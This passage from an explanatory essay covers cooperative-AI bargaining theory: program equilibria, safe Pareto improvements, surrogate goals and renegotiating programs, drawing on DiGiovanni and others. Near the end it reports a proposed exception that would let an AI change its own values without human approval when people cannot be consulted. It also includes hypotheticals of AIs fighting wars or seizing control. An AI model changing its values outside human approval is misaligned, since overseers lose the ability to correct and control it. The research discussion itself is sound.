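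For proportional punishment to limit the damage, both agents must also have adopted it before either learns what the other has claimed. If one has committed to destroying the whole pie unless it gets 60%, the other's restraint won't prevent that.

### Commitments that depend on each other

Many useful agreements need conditional commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives the example of a driver in heavy traffic who will make room for another car only if its driver commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. Unconditional commitments often can't produce such agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who commits unconditionally to cooperating only makes it safe for the other to defect.

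In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. A simple program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 5. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The program only compares two pieces of text, so it can't get stuck simulating a program that is simulating it.

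In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a related result, the commitment folk theorem, for two-player games in which each player's commitment can depend on the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that these commitments are also voluntary, since a player may decline to make one and play the original game.

Both theorems show that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. An outcome qualifies if it is possible in the game and gives each player at least as much as he could guarantee himself against an opponent trying to hurt him. In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, a driver can always guarantee himself 1 by swerving. So the drivers can sustain the outcome in which both swerve and each gets 3, which is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game. They can also sustain either outcome in which only one driver swerves,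 or any mixture of these outcomes.

The theorems don't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach, so the players can end up racing again, this time over whose condition applies. Suppose one program has both drivers swerve if a shared coin lands heads, and only driver B swerve if it lands tails. Driver A then gets 3.5 on average and B gets 2. Another program reverses the roles. Each program goes straight if the other driver has submitted anything but an exact copy, so the drivers crash if each submits the program that favors them.

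If both drivers submit the same program, they avoid a crash, and neither can gain by changing. But each prefers the program that favours him. In the symmetric equilibrium, each submits his own favourite with probability 7/11 and the other's favourite otherwise. They crash whenever their programs differ, which happens 54% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 1.27. In ordinary Chicken, they crash 25% of the time and each expects a payoff of 2. Conditional commitments therefore leave them worse off in this equilibrium, although they also create equilibria that both would prefer.

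More flexible programs can clash too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants have to arrange a meeting.

| Time chosen | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

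Person 1 thinks that person 2 has probably submitted a program that asks for slot 2 but accepts slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1". Such a program would be sensible, because it gets slot 2 if the other program yields and avoids a clash if it doesn't. Person 1's best response is to submit "always slot 1". Person 2 reasons the same way and submits "always slot 2", so they never meet. Each made the best choice given his belief about the other, but both beliefs were wrong.

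A conditional commitment weakens a side's bargaining power only if its condition rewards an opponent for being stubborn. A program that gives in to firm demands encourages opponents to make them, but one that cooperates only with a copy of itself makes no such concession. Each side needs a program that the other can read, and both must submit their programs before either commits unconditionally. Zhu and colleagues point out that revealing a whole strategy or its source code may be impractical.

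Their own alternative requires less openness. Each agent proposes an action, sees what the others have proposed, and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds only if everyone accepts it. Otherwise, the agents play the game without commitments. Two drivers who disagreed about the plan would play ordinary Chicken, with its 25% risk of a crash, instead of crashing for certain. This works as long as neither driver has another way to commit on his own.

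### Padding the cars

The proposals so far still leave the players to choose among good outcomes or decide who committed first. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to improve outcomes while leaving such questions open. They considered people who let representatives play a game for them and can't predict how the representatives will play, or even assign probabilities to the possibilities. A change to the instructions these people give is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played.

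Suppose two people in a game of Chicken have chauffeurs drive for them. They also pad the cars, so that a crash is worth 0.5 to each of them instead of 0. Padding alone backfires, because chauffeurs go straight more often when they know a crash is milder. But the owners could pay the chauffeurs as if the cars had no padding. The table gives the results in the mixed equilibrium.

| | Each chauffeur goes straight | Risk of a crash | Each owner expects |
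|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 50% | 25% | 2.00 |
| Padding, and the chauffeurs allow for it | 67% | 44% | 1.67 |
| Padding, but the chauffeurs' pay ignores it | 50% | 25% | 2.13 |

The improvement in the last row is "safe" because it doesn't depend on the mixed equilibrium being the right forecast. The padding makes no difference if the chauffeurs would never have crashed, and each owner gains 0.5 if they would always have crashed. To prove such results, Oesterheld and Conitzer have to connect the two games by assuming, roughly, that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way and avoid any option that is always worse than another.

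Two governments could apply the same idea to a war. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the disputed territory equals its chance of winning the war. In the earlier example, a war over territory worth 100 left each government with 40. With equal chances of winning, a lottery would be worth 50 to each on average. But the governments would have to keep negotiating as if failure would still mean war. If they took the lottery into account, each would insist on at least 50 instead of 40, making agreement harder.

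DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, emphasises that the two sides don't have to agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo's AIs went to war because one used the Nash solution and the other used Kalai-Smorodinsky. They could keep those principles and the resulting demands, and agree only to fight less destructively. Neither would give up bargaining power, because neither would lower its demand.

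A safe Pareto improvement is better than the original instructions, but it isn't necessarily the best choice available. An owner who can change his chauffeur's instructions could instead order him to go straight whatever happens. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the justification for the whole approach. People would need some other reason to choose the padded cars over every other change they could make.

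### Giving the blackmailer something harmless to threaten

A target can sometimes make a safe Pareto improvement on its own by adopting a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann described in 2017. The target comes to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that threateners will threaten that instead.

Suppose the mayor returns to her hypnotist, and this time he gives her a dread of being squirted with a water pistol, as strong as her dread of exposure, instead of implanting a refusal. Exposing her would lower the crime boss's payoff by 1, and squirting her in public would lower it by 0.9. She gives in to four out of five threats of either kind, so he threatens to squirt her. The first number in each cell is the mayor's payoff, judged by what she cared about before the hypnosis, and the second is the boss's.

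| | He threatens to expose her | He threatens to squirt her |
|---|---|---|
| She gives in (80%) | −10, 20 | −10, 20 |
| She refuses (20%) | −100, −1 | 0, −0.9 |
| Average | −28, 15.8 | −8, 15.82 |

The mayor pays blackmail just as often as before, but when she refuses, she now ends up wet instead of ruined. The boss also does slightly better, so he has no reason to object.

The substitute must not be much easier for the boss to carry out than the original threat. If squirting her had no downside for him, a threat would be worth making however rarely she gave in, and she would receive more of them. But he may doubt that the hypnosis worked and prefer the original threat. DiGiovanni suggests that a target could compensate the threatener for this risk by giving in just as readily to a substitute that is considerably easier to carry out. The mayor would then have to weigh the greater chance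 of deflecting each threat against the likelihood of attracting more.

Only the target has to adopt a surrogate goal, since the threatener just picks whichever threat suits him better. But the timing may be crucial. Suppose the mayor knows she will be hypnotized next week, but decides how often to refuse while she still has her old goals. She expects a refusal to get her nothing worse than a soaking, so she decides to refuse everything. The boss foresees this and threatens to expose her instead. If the hypnosis comes first, she dreads both threats equally when she decides, so she has no reason to refuse more often. DiGiovanni therefore says that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

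### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players would choose a safe Pareto improvement individually, when each has his own beliefs about the other and acts on them. Their players submit programs that can renegotiate. Such a program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default, which is whatever its owner would have submitted otherwise.
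2. If so, it works out what would happen if both defaults were played.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they play the improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults.

The two people arranging a meeting could keep "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" as their defaults and both propose slot 3 if these clash. Each would then get 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example with higher stakes, in which two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a powerful AI they will create. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both use renegotiation programs, they still make these incompatible demands, but then each tries to take control without using doomsday devices. Someone will probably lose badly, but both prefer this to certain destruction.

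A player loses nothing by making his program willing to renegotiate if he is sure that the other player won't treat him more harshly for it. He gets what he would have got anyway unless the programs agree on an improvement, which gives him at least as much. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose the program that can renegotiate.

Players may still propose different improvements, which would repeat the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of outcomes it would accept, and a fixed rule selects an efficient outcome from those on both lists. (An outcome is efficient if no change would help one player without hurting the other.) Each list can depend on the other player's. Otherwise, a player who lists a modest outcome for use against a stubborn opponent might also end up with it against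 an accommodating one, who would have agreed to something better.

Under these conditions, each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff he could get in any efficient outcome. In simple bargaining, this is what he would get if he gave the other side everything it wanted. How much the guarantee helps depends on how much worse a clash would be.

| Dispute | Payoff from a clash | Guaranteed payoff |
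|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting | 0 | 1 |
| Samin's version of Chicken | −100 | −1 |
| Dividing a pie | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee rules out the catastrophe for the two drivers. It doesn't help two bargainers who have each demanded 60% of a pie, because losing the pie is no worse for either of them than letting the other have all of it. It doesn't prevent war in the territorial dispute either, because war leaves each government with 40, which is better than complete surrender.

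The players could do better than this. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, for example, would give each of them 2 on average. But suppose person 1 is known to accept a coin toss after a clash. Person 2 can agree to slot 1 and get 1, or insist on slot 2 and get 2 on average from the coin toss. So he insists, and person 1 loses any chance of getting 3 by agreement. If person 1 will fall back only on slot 3, person 2 gets 1 from a clash, the same as he would get by giving in. Offering a better fallback than slot 3 can therefore reward the other side for holding out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for this reason, players can have beliefs that satisfy all the assumptions and still lead them to offer nothing better than the guaranteed minimum.

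Even this modest fallback may make players bolder. If person 2 can count on slot 3 after a clash, he gets 3 if person 1 gives way and 1 if not, so he loses nothing by always insisting on slot 2. The same is true of person 1. The fallback then acts like padding that the chauffeurs know about. DiGiovanni's agenda credits Lukas Finnveden with a version of this objection and says the program needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally. A player could instead offer it only to opponents who don't bargain harder as a result. DiGiovanni thinks this repair is probably straightforward but hasn't confirmed it formally.

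The result also assumes idealised conditions in which the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can read the other program well enough to tell how it would have responded to a different one. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds if one side commits first, though he wants to check this more carefully. Renegotiation has no effect unless both programs include it, but each player can decide on his own to include it, without having to change his original demand.

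### What remains open

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. The agenda treats the effect on demands as one of the main unsolved questions and distinguishes two conditions an opponent might set for taking part in a safe Pareto improvement.

- An agent's demand should be the same as if the opponent had declined to take part.
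- An agent's demand should be the same as if the agent had known, before choosing it, that the opponent would decline.

An agent could meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it demands 60% of a pie from every opponent, even those who decline to take part in the arrangement, because it expects most to take part and make clashes less harmful. If it had known that this opponent would decline, it would have demanded only 50%. Its demand doesn't respond to the opponent's choice, but the prospect of milder clashes has still raised it. Renegotiation programs meet the first condition automatically if the players choose them independently. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary. If it is, AI developers would have to be more careful about the order in which their systems adopt surrogate goals and make other decisions.

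DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. An early commitment might prevent an AI from adopting one later. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misbehaviour, but if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult people.

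The agenda proposes testing whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni says that, in his group's experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group has published some initial tests and is building a benchmark, but that very limited staff capacity is slowing the work.

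According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, a later post gives three reasons an agent might still decline a safe Pareto improvement. Taking part might lead to higher demands, the two sides might insist on different improvements, or the choice might signal how aggressive the agent is. The result on renegotiation sets aside the signaling problem by assuming that the players choose their programs independently. If one side chose first, the other could treat its willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness and demand more.
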